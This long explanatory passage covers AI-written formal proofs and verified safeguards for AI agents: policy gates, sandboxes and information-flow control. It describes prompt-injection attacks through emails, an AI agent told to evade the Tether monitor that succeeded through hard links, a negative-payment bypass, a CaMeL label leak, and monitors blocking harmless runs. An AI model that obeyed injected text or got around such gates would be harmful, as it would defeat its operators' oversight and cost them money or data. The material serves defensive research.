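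Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification had been "too expensive for almost everyone". Twenty person-years of specialist work might cost several million dollars, which would be justified to prevent a catastrophe but not to prevent 11,000 a year in bad refunds. As long as proofs cost this much, it makes sense to require them only where a failure would do enormous damage.

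### The software proofs of 2026

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected language models to change these economics. In *Prediction* (2025), he argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for them, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof. If a model invents a false step, it has to try again, but no one relies on the mistake.

Formal verification still faced a serious obstacle in June 2026, according to a presentation from Lean (2026). One standard technique automatically turns code and its specification into a list of statements to prove, but it had not yet scaled in proof assistants such as Lean.

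Four months later, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs about existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which feeds a library huge numbers of varied inputs and records any crash. The researchers turned the expected results of existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements about the compiled programs.

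EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs about 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. Claude proved that, for each entry point, the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked each proof. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

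The whole project took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the total length as about 180 million lines, or around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The total is 900 times as long as the seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of quality, and seL4's proof established much more about its program than the absence of crashes. But the comparison shows that the supply of human proof writers now does little to limit this sort of work.

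OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Attempting a proof is useful even when the program is faulty, because the attempt often leads to the input that breaks it.

The guarantee covers only particular entry points in a model of a single-threaded RISC-V computer with a fixed amount of memory, so it does not establish that the libraries are secure in general. OpenNET lists errors from multithreading, code loaded at runtime, and misbehaving hardware among the risks outside the proofs. A program can also exit normally after computing the wrong answer. Claude found no proof for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try.

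Some experiments covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matched a formal description of how Python should behave. That proof didn't show that the interpreter agreed with the version of Python people usually use, so the researchers tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so differences were all in known edge cases.

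Few ordinary servers use RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published the week after Anthropic's announcement, presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a far more common and more complicated type of processor. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 believe it is the first published proof of its kind. Because the proof is about compiled code, a bug in the compiler cannot undermine it.

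*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's project, published in November, on the security of the messaging service Signal. An AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. A team of other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it established the approved specification.

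The proofs cover Signal's initial key exchange and the way it keeps changing keys during a conversation. The proven properties include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after an attacker has broken into it. Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

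By one count, the proof is about 6.5 million lines long and rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the length as over three million lines. Nobody is going to read a proof of either length, but a small team could read 26,000 lines carefully. The result is also limited in scope. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the compiled test program covers one-to-one sessions and messages, not everything in Signal's library.

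### Whether cheap proofs belong at lower tiers

If AI can verify parts of 123 libraries in a few weeks, high cost is no longer a good general reason to exempt the lower tiers. Kleppmann noted that cheaper proofs make it affordable to verify much more software. But the cost of writing proofs has fallen much more than the cost of deciding what to prove.

Both large projects started with unusually well-defined properties to prove. Not crashing is desirable in almost any program, and the fuzz tests already provided a way to check for it. Cryptographers had spent decades defining properties such as forward secrecy. Nobody has a comparably precise and accepted definition of controllability, which RT3 applicants would have to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues more generally that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and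 building the right model.

An agent's scaffold is closer to the libraries than to the language model. In an experiment that Tolmach and Klaus discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into Lean, and sometimes into TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes, including fixes for race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which things happen. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and the specification that someone chose.

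That gap is manageable for a small policy gate because the shop's manager can read an English version of rule R1 and dispute it. If AI can write the proof in an afternoon, it might cost less than one bad refund. A regulator could reasonably require such a proof for any gate that controls large payments, even if the agent behind it belongs in a low tier.

The same savings don't carry over to proving that an RT3 system will never resist being turned off. If Anthropic's method could handle the software that runs a language model, it might prove that the software never crashes on any email under 64 MB. The model could still read such an email and write a tool call that sends money to a thief. Easier proofs therefore weaken the case for requiring proof *only* at the top tier, but they have not yet made that tier's requirement much easier to meet.

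### Whether the requirement is a disguised ban

One objection to the RT3 rule is that nobody can meet it, so it amounts to a ban. On this view, legislators who want to ban the most capable agents should say so and defend the ban openly, including the loss to people who would have benefited. Sending companies to a certification office that must refuse them all would only hide the decision.

The Future of Life Institute's partial answer is that it expects the requirement to become achievable. It suggests that AI systems may soon turn the useful knowledge a neural network has learnt into code that people can verify, which companies would deploy in place of the network. The software proofs of 2026 support the part of this forecast about AI writing proofs, but give much less support to the idea that a general-purpose agent's abilities could be turned into ordinary code. AI wrote the verified Python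 interpreter from scratch, but what an interpreter has to do was already well understood.

Another reply is that licensing always puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A drug company cannot sell a drug without evidence from trials, and few people would call that a ban on drugs. The comparison is fair about the burden of proof, but a drug company knows what trial to run, and many applicants succeed. An RT3 applicant would have neither an agreed specification nor a known method for proving the broadest claims about the system.

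Supporters could also accept the objection and defend a temporary ban. The institute already proposes to prohibit RT4 systems, and it cites human cloning and biological weapons as technologies that governments have successfully banned. It also argues that narrower AI tools could provide almost all the benefits people expect from more general systems. If that is right, little would be lost by keeping RT3 systems off the market for years, but people who doubt it will expect a much larger loss, and calling the rule a safety standard does not settle that disagreement.

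The strength of the objection depends on what the proof has to cover. If it must cover everything the system might do, the rule is a ban for now. If it only has to cover the policy gate and the stop button, a company could probably comply fairly soon, but the public would get a much weaker guarantee than the institute's phrase "mathematically proven to be controllable" suggests. A regulator under commercial pressure might start with the broad requirement and gradually settle for the narrow one. To prevent this, the authority could publish the exact specifications in advance and state plainly that deployment is prohibited until someone meets them.

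### Whether proof is required in the wrong place

Another complaint is that the tiers require proof where it is hardest to produce. A system with one narrow job usually has a short specification, so a proof about it is often feasible, yet its tier requires only an audit or a risk estimate. The institute insists on a proof for general agents, which take on tasks that nobody listed in advance.

One argument for demanding proof only at the top tier is that safety requirements should rise with the possible harm, even if the most dangerous systems are also the hardest to verify. For many simple systems, testing is adequate. If a shop needs to know that its agent makes fewer than one bad payment in 2,000 emails, 6,000 representative trials without a bad payment are enough evidence, and a proof that the agent never makes one would add little.

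This reply is weaker when someone is trying to make the system fail. A thief can look for an email that the 6,000 trials missed, and the shop's low tier won't deter him. If a simple gate can stop the theft and it is easy to prove that the gate works, there is little reason to skip the proof. So the complaint is a good argument for adding easy proofs at the lower tiers, but it doesn't show that a weaker standard would be safe at the top.

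Requiring proofs for simple gates would also give regulators practice. They would learn how to read a specification, which assumptions to question and how companies present narrow proofs as broad ones. They could make their early mistakes on refund agents, where an error costs a few thousand. Under the institute's present scheme, the first proof about an AI system that a national authority has to judge could concern one of the most dangerous systems ever built.

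## Proving that a gate blocks forbidden tool calls

The policy gate is the easiest part of an agent to verify, because a proof about it holds regardless of what the language model outputs. Language models don't reliably separate commands from data, so AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises treating the model as an untrusted actor.

### The theorem

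The gate keeps a record s of whatever its rules need, such as today's payments and the approvals that managers have given. When the model proposes a call a, the gate computes allow(s, a). If the result is yes, the scaffold executes the call and the gate updates its record. If the result is no, the scaffold does nothing and the record stays as it was. For a rule R, the theorem is:

for every sequence of proposed calls a₁, …, aₙ, of any length, the trace of executed calls satisfies R

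The language model doesn't appear in the theorem, so the proof about the gate still holds if the supplier replaces the model. The shop does have to repeat its tests.

Security engineers call a gate like this a reference monitor. The idea comes from a 1972 report for the US Air Force by James Anderson, who wanted a monitor that nobody could tamper with, that handled every access, and that was small enough to analyse completely. The theorem relies on the first two conditions, and the third makes it practical to prove.

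### Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate has to allow or block each call when it arrives, with no information about what will happen later. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that, because of this limit, a monitor that only watches a program's steps and stops forbidden ones can enforce only safety properties, as he and Bowen Alpern had defined them in the 1980s.

Suppose a gate enforces a rule exactly, permitting every trace that satisfies it and cutting off every trace that violates it. When the gate cuts off a trace, only a finite part of it has occurred. If some continuation of that part could still satisfy the rule, the gate has wrongly blocked a good trace. So every violation of the rule must become certain after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets this condition is called a safety property.

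The shop's rules R1 (no payment above 1,000 without a recorded approval) and R2 (at most 10,000 a day) pass this test. Once the agent has paid 1,800 without an approval, nothing it does later can make the trace comply, so the gate can refuse the call that would complete the violation. R4, which requires the shop to pay every approved refund eventually, fails the test. If a manager approves a refund on Monday and it is still unpaid on Tuesday, the agent might pay it on Wednesday or any later day, so the gate can never detect a definite violation.

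The gate also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't enforce "the shop pays within 14 days", because it can't stop time from passing. To guarantee payment by the deadline, the shop needs a component that makes payments, such as a nightly program that pays approved refunds in order, and a separate proof that this program gets through its queue in time.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) cites Schneider's result as a limit on its own gate, which can enforce safety properties of single traces but not liveness. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) builds the distinction into a language for rules about traces. One example is G(search → F cite), where G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step", so every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Like Soteria's monitor, the AgentLTL software checks each proposed call against the trace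 so far. An "eventually" rule can't be definitely broken while the agent is still running, so the software checks it at the end, when it can report a violation but not prevent it.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) translates similar rules into finite automata, machines that have a fixed number of states and read a trace one step at a time. Because such a machine can't add up payments of arbitrary size, separate code evaluates comparisons such as "today's total plus this amount is at most 10,000" and passes the automaton only the result, true or false.

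### The daily limit as a proof by induction

R2 is simple enough to prove by hand. Let T be the gate's running total for today and P the amount the bank has really paid out. The gate uses the rule

allow(T, a) ⇔ a > 0 ∧ T + a ≤ 10,000

and adds a to T just before it releases the payment. The invariant to prove is P ≤ T ≤ 10,000.

At the start of the day P and T are both zero, so the invariant holds. Now suppose that it holds before some call. There are three cases:

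- The call is not a payment, so P and T stay the same.
- The call is a payment and the gate refuses it, so P and T again stay the same.
- The call is a payment of a and the gate permits it. The new total is T + a, which is at most 10,000 because the gate has just checked. P rises by a if the bank makes the payment and doesn't change if the bank rejects it, so P is still no greater than T.

No call can break the invariant, so it holds however many payments the model proposes.

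The proof fails without the condition a > 0. A thief's email might get the model to propose a payment of −5,000. The gate would lower T by 5,000, the bank would reject the payment, and the gate would then permit 5,000 more than it should. T would never exceed 10,000, so the gate's records would not show the overspending. Anyone trying to prove that P ≤ T would run into this case, which a tester might never think of.

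The proof also assumes that the gate finishes checking one call before it starts on the next. Otherwise two simultaneous payments of 6,000 could both pass, so the shop should make payments wait in a queue. The gate also has to save T in permanent storage, because otherwise a crash would reset it and let the agent spend up to the daily limit again.

### Seven theorems about 24 rules

Realistic policies are much longer than R2. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities developed Tether, a gate for agents that type commands into a computer. Its test policy has 24 rules, plus lists of permitted hosts and exempt folders. Sistla and colleagues say that policies of this size quickly become complex and error-prone, so they also state what the policy is meant to achieve as seven invariants and prove these in Lean.

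One invariant is that no data reaches a host on a blocklist. Another is that once the agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data, the gate refuses every attempt to gain administrator rights. Like the proof of R2, these proofs use induction on the trace, so they hold for traces of any length. A language model writes each proof and Lean's kernel checks it. If a policy doesn't satisfy an invariant, the language model can look for a sequence of permitted actions that violates it.

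Sistla and colleagues also proved some general facts about Tether's policy language. Adding a permissive rule can't undo a refusal by another rule in the same policy, and the order of the rules makes no difference. A refused action leaves the gate's record unchanged, which is the second case in the proof of R2. These facts hold whatever the rules are, so they rule out some surprises for anyone who later edits the policy.

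The Lean definitions in these proofs also run as the gate, so nobody has to translate a verified policy into another programming language. Amazon's policy language Cedar instead has a specification in Lean and a separate, faster program that handles real requests. Its engineers run both on the same inputs to check that they agree. The proofs cover the specification, and the tests provide evidence that the program matches it.

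### Asking a solver what a new policy permits

Policies change. Someone adds a tool, raises a limit or makes an exception, and a reviewer has to work out what the gate will now let through. An SMT solver can answer this with a containment query:

is there an action x such that new(x) ∧ ¬old(x)?

If the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, it has proved that the new policy permits nothing the old one refused. Otherwise it returns a solution, a specific action for the reviewer to examine.

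AWS gives an example in which a human reviewer could easily get the answer wrong. The old policy permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. The new policy makes an exception only if the order includes a limited-edition product *and* has more than 200 items. The change adds a condition, so at first glance it seems to make the policy stricter. Let q be the number of items and let L mean that the order includes a limited-edition product. The query is then

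q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200) ∧ ¬(q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L)

The first and last parts can both be true only if L is true, and the middle part then requires q to be at most 200. So every limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items is a solution. AWS mentions an order of 73 items, and its tool labels the new policy "more permissive".

AWS designed Cedar to make such analysis possible, so the language has no loops and stores nothing between requests. A gate that uses Cedar refuses every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. AWS's analysis can also find a policy that permits nothing, such as one that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once, or a pair of rules in which one cancels the other. AWS runs these checks when someone attaches a policy to its gate, and the attachment fails if the checks find an error. The checks would not detect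 an incorrect value, such as a limit of 5,000 that should have been 500.

NVIDIA uses containment queries for long-running agents that may need permissions nobody planned for. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces the method, which uses the SMT solver Z3 and builds on earlier proofs about access policies at AWS. The system, described in NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, runs each agent in a sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. An operator sets a boundary on permissions. When someone proposes a policy change, the prover either establishes that the permissions stay within the boundary or finds a concrete action that exceeds it.

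This gives a reviewer better evidence than reading two long policy files side by side. But the result covers only "modeled permissions", so the proof doesn't cover any policy feature that the prover's formulas leave out. A request can also be within the boundary and still be much too broad. For example, if the boundary includes a folder of customer records and the agent needs only one file from it, a request for the whole folder still passes the containment query.

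Interest in these tools grew quickly during 2026. In August, Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced that Z3 could check rules written in CEL, Google's Common Expression Language. Google was concerned that an AI system might fit a policy so closely to the existing tests that it passed them all but failed in use. In November, Raman's *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026) announced that OpenShell was adopting Cedar, partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always complete the comparison and give a correct answer.

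The containment checks in Cedar and OpenShell concern one action at a time, so they can't establish by themselves that a day's payments stay below 10,000. But a solver can still help with R2, because the induction step is about a single call. The shop can ask whether any T and a satisfy

T ≤ 10,000 ∧ allow(T, a) ∧ T + a > 10,000

No values do, so no permitted payment takes T over the limit. A person or a proof assistant then only has to extend the proof from one call to all calls.

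### Proving code that an AI wrote

Many shops have nobody who can write a formal policy. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, let a language model turn an English request into a policy function in the programming language Python. The model also writes conditions that should hold before and after the function runs. After some ordinary tests, an automatic verifier called Nagini tries to prove

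{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if condition C_pre holds when program p starts, p finishes and C_post holds at the end. For R2, C_pre could be that the amount is positive and the running total is between 0 and 10,000, and C_post could be that p returns "allow" only if the total plus the amount is at most 10,000. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

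On a benchmark of attacks against agents, 51.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none succeeded when VeriGuard was added. Little of this improvement came from formal proof. A language model that checked whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40% of its tasks, compared with 63% under VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added verification. Any benefit from the proof would be in situations that the benchmark doesn't include.

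The proof also depends on C_post being the right condition. The same kind of model writes both the function and the conditions, so both could contain the same misreading of the request. Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person has to check the conditions.

### Facts the gate takes on trust

A correct policy can still lead to a wrong decision if the gate receives wrong information. In VeriGuard, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the arguments of the policy function. Suppose a thief's email causes this model to report a payment of 100 when the agent is about to pay 5,000. The verified function will correctly approve a payment of 100, and the shop will lose 5,000. The theorem is supposed to hold for every model output, but here the gate's input depends on a model's output. The gate could avoid this by reading the amount directly from the tool call.

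Even then, the gate and the payment tool must read the call the same way. If the call contains the text "1.000", the gate may read it as one while a bank that uses the continental European format reads it as one thousand.

AWS's example separates facts that the model can influence from facts that it can't. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model can't alter. The number of items comes from the model's own tool call, so the policy has to limit it. For R1, only managers should be able to write to the record of approvals. An agent with write access could approve its own payments, and every trace would still satisfy R1.

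People can also make mistakes in the facts a gate relies on. The software company Oracle describes a gate for an agent that cleans up unused cloud computers. The gate blocks the agent from shutting down a production computer, meaning one that real customers depend on, without an approved change request. The gate identifies production computers by their labels, so if someone forgot to label one, the agent can shut it down without approval. Oracle says the method depends on accurate facts and on rules with good coverage.

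### Calls that bypass the gate

AWS's gate enforces its policy only on tool traffic that passes through it. If the refund agent can also run programs on a computer where the shop's bank password is saved in a file, it could use that password to pay a thief without calling the pay tool. The theorems about R1 and R2 would still be true of the gate, but the gate would not stop that payment.

OpenShell tries to close such routes in two ways. First, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, which also apply to code the agent writes and programs it starts. Second, the agent never holds the real passwords. A supervisor outside the sandbox adds them to a request after it passes the policy checks. If the refund agent did get around the supervisor, the bank would reject its request because it lacked a valid password.

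With this design, the claim that every payment passes the gate depends on the operating system, the network settings and the safekeeping of the passwords. Besides the proof checker, Tether's trusted base includes the Linux kernel, the software that traces programs, the driver for the temporary filesystem, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime. A bug in any of these could let a forbidden action through even if every theorem holds. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox from their guarantee.

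### Commands that do more than they show

A call such as pay(900, account) has one purpose, which the gate can identify from the call. Coding agents, however, usually have a tool that runs any command on a computer. The command "python tidy.py" might delete a folder, upload a customer list or do nothing, depending on what is in the file. A gate that checks only the command cannot reliably distinguish these outcomes.

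Tether runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. The command works on a temporary layer over the real files, and a proxy holds back its network traffic. Tether records every request the command makes to the operating system and reduces this record to eleven kinds of simple action, such as read, copy, delete and upload. If the policy permits the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards them.

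Whether a tool call is allowed can depend on what the agent did earlier. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file and then repeats the upload command. Tether permits the first upload and refuses the second, because it tracks where data came from.

To test Tether, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. In some runs the agent had only an ordinary task, while in others it also had a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands before they run.

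| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 |

Auto Mode failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts, which is where Tether's method should help most. But once it had Tether's policy, Auto Mode raised fewer false alarms than Tether did.

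Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could observe and model every action. The test left out runs with database queries or background programs, for example, which Tether can block but can't yet follow in detail. It also left out attacks that break no rule about files or networks, such as a malicious change to a program the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues put 28% of one benchmark's runs and 22% of the other's in this last group, and say no formal monitor could handle them. They also used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so Tether could do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

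The Lean proofs do not cover the step that turns system requests into simple actions, and this step was a weak point. When Sistla and colleagues told an AI agent to get around an early version of Tether, its attacks succeeded 40% of the time. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. After repairs, the success rate on the ten test tasks fell to zero by the third version. The earlier successes did not contradict the proofs, which start from the list of simple actions and are based on the assumption that it is complete. This step is also the main source of overhead. The tracing tool slowed the experiments significantly, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with a faster one.

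Another solution is to give the agent a less powerful tool. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents a system that runs scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the computer. A script can read a file or restart a service only through operations that the system provides, and the system checks each one against a Cedar policy. The gate therefore doesn't have to infer what a script did. But an agent restricted to such scripts can't freely use the thousands of existing programs that make a command line useful.

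### Blocked calls and unfinished work

The shop also needs evidence that its agent can still do its job under the gate's rules. A solver can provide some of this evidence by checking whether the policy refuses any action the shop needs, such as an approved refund of up to 5,000 while the day's total is below 5,000. If the formula describing such a refusal is unsatisfiable, the gate permits all of these actions. The check doesn't show whether the agent will propose them.

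False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Tether stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, a gate with that rate would stop about 470 harmless runs for every attack. People reviewing them all may start approving them without looking, a danger that AWS calls approval fatigue. Many of Tether's false alarms were reasonable, since 50 of the 74 involved unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 came from commands that read secret files, often by accident, as when a search through every folder on a computer opens them along with the rest.

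The agent's usefulness also depends on what happens after a refusal. Miculicich and colleagues tried several responses with the same agent. Ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Blocking the offending action and letting the agent continue raised the completion rate to 38%. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised it to 62%, but 12% of attacks then succeeded because nothing forced the agent to comply. Combining the explanation with a firm block on the offending tool call gave the best results. The agent completed 63% of tasks, and almost no attacks succeeded.

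Elkoussy and Perez found a similar tension when they tested seven language models on tasks with prescribed steps. In their gentler setting, the software blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model repeats it. Five of the seven models followed the procedures more closely in this setting. It would be useless for R2, because a thief's email could tell the agent to repeat the blocked call. In the stricter setting, the software ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Three models then scored lower on compliance than they did with no enforcement, since they could no longer recover from their mistakes.

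Stopping an agent halfway can also do damage. Suppose the refund agent marks an order as refunded and then proposes the payment, which the gate refuses because the shop has reached its daily limit. The shop's records now show a refund that the customer never received. Elkoussy and Perez warn about this kind of inconsistency and say that the right response might be to block, warn, undo earlier steps or call a person, depending on the case. Here, the shop could remove the agent's permission to mark orders as refunded and have the payment tool update the order once the bank confirms the payment.

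## Proving where untrusted text and private data can go

The call pay(900, 5512) looks the same whether account 5512 came from the shop's records or from a thief's email. So a gate that checks only the call can't enforce R3, the rule that the account number must come from company records and never from an email. The scaffold also has to track where each value came from. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name information-flow control.

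The main threat is prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction inside an email or web page as if the user had given it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a stranger who emails an AI assistant and tells it to forward all of its owner's emails. Training and filters make such attacks fail more often but can't rule them out. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites tests in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. Information-flow control treats every email as possibly malicious and limits what any email can affect, so it doesn't depend on recognising the malicious ones. One can try to prove that the limit holds.

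### How labels combine

Every value carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, public or secret. A value computed from several others is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and secret if any of them is secret. A list of permitted readers can replace the secret label. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

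Each tool has a policy about labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, is allowed only if both the decision to act and the arguments are trusted. A message can be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

Language models complicate this because nobody can reliably tell which sentence in a model's input led to which word in its output. To be safe, the scaffold assumes that all of the input influenced all of the output, and gives the output the combined label of all the text the model has read.

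### The account number in the email

Suppose a thief asks the refund agent to pay into account 5512:

1. The mail tool returns the email, and the scaffold labels it untrusted.
2. The scaffold adds the email to the text the model reads, so everything the model writes from then on is untrusted.
3. The model proposes pay(900, 5512), and the account number carries the untrusted label.
4. The policy for pay requires a trusted account number, so the gate refuses the call.

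The email might cause the model to output a claim that the number came from company records. This would not change the number's label, because the scaffold assigns labels regardless of what the model writes about them.

The gate would also refuse a payment to the right account, since the model has already read an email. The usual solution is for the scaffold to store the email in a variable and show only the variable's name to the model that plans the payment. That model can still write a plan that looks up the customer's account and pays it. If the customer's identity comes from her login on the shop's website, the account number is trusted and the payment goes through.

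This approach also closes the gap in the single-trace version of R3 that lets an email direct the refund to customer 4417's genuine account. Under Costa and colleagues' rules, a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments and of the data it reads. The number 4417 came from the email, so the account number that the lookup returns is untrusted and the gate blocks the payment. The same rule would block a refund to an honest customer who identifies herself only in the text of her email, so the shop needs a trusted way to identify her, such as the login.

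### Noninterference

The property behind R3 is noninterference: changing the untrusted input cannot change the protected output. Let r be the shop's records and instructions, let e and e′ be any two emails, and let A(r, e) be the account the agent pays. Then noninterference requires

for all r, e and e′: A(r, e) = A(r, e′)

For private data, the secret varies instead, and whatever an outsider can observe must stay the same.

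Noninterference is a hyperproperty, which means it compares traces, so no single trace can show a violation. If an agent reads an email and then pays account 7731, the payment is a violation only if a different email would have sent the money elsewhere, and the agent's run produces only one of the two traces needed to check this. Labels are therefore used to mark every value that might have been different in another run, and a proof has to show that every such value is labeled.

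It is easy to miss one. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a classic error in CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind. The following program, in simplified form, leaks whether a secret balance is high:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider)
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and is labeled secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and labeled public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether the balance is high by checking whether the email arrived. CaMeL missed this leak because it raised a variable's label only on the branch the program took, and the leak came from the branch the program skipped.

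Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and used Lean to prove noninterference for every program in it, including code a language model writes during a run. Because language models' outputs are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes. It also allows protected information to affect whether a run finishes. If two runs that should look alike fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, the differences between the probabilities of their visible outcomes add up to at most d₁ + d₂. If both runs always finish, the probabilities are identical. For the refund agent, such a guarantee means an email might stop a refund but could not redirect it.

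### Disclosures that are part of the job

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. If the refund agent tells a customer when her parcel left the warehouse, it reveals private data on purpose. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same gate, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that he couldn't learn from the reference agent.

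In one example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The agent passes the test if it follows an injected instruction to send the calendar, because the attacker could have gotten the calendar by requesting a meeting. It fails if it follows an injected instruction to include her password reset code, which a meeting request would not have revealed.

Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that an agent is relatively secure if, on first reading untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The refund agent can't work this way, because it has to pay after reading an email. Relative security, as Dongol defines it, also covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injected payment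 that reveals nothing.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in 2025. It uses two language models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a Python program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values, such as a date or a summary, but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy function checks this record before each tool call.

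An injected instruction can therefore corrupt a value but can't add a step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. CaMeL had no proof that its tracking was sound, and its developers called formalisation a "crucial direction". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of CaMeL that checks the program before it runs and can reject any plan in which the recipient or amount of a payment depends on untrusted data.

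Microsoft's FIDES, the system in Costa and colleagues' paper, lets the model plan one step at a time. It shows the model trusted results and hides untrusted ones in variables. The model may open a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and it can no longer take consequential actions. It can instead ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the hidden text. A policy may accept the answer as safe enough, since an attacker could control only one bit. But that bit could decide whether the refund agent issues a refund, so a customer who can turn "no" into "yes" could get one she doesn't deserve, even if it goes to the account in the records.

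The formal claim for FIDES is explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any path the agent takes, carrying out the same steps with different secrets has the same visible effects. An observer may still learn something about the secrets from which path the agent took. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive in practice because it would essentially stop an agent from writing anything public after it reads a secret.

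### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. When Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. The ordinary agent completed between 70% and 99% of tasks, depending on the setting, while FIDES with policies completed between 41% and 59%. Better models narrow this gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of tasks in the travel setting, up from 41%.

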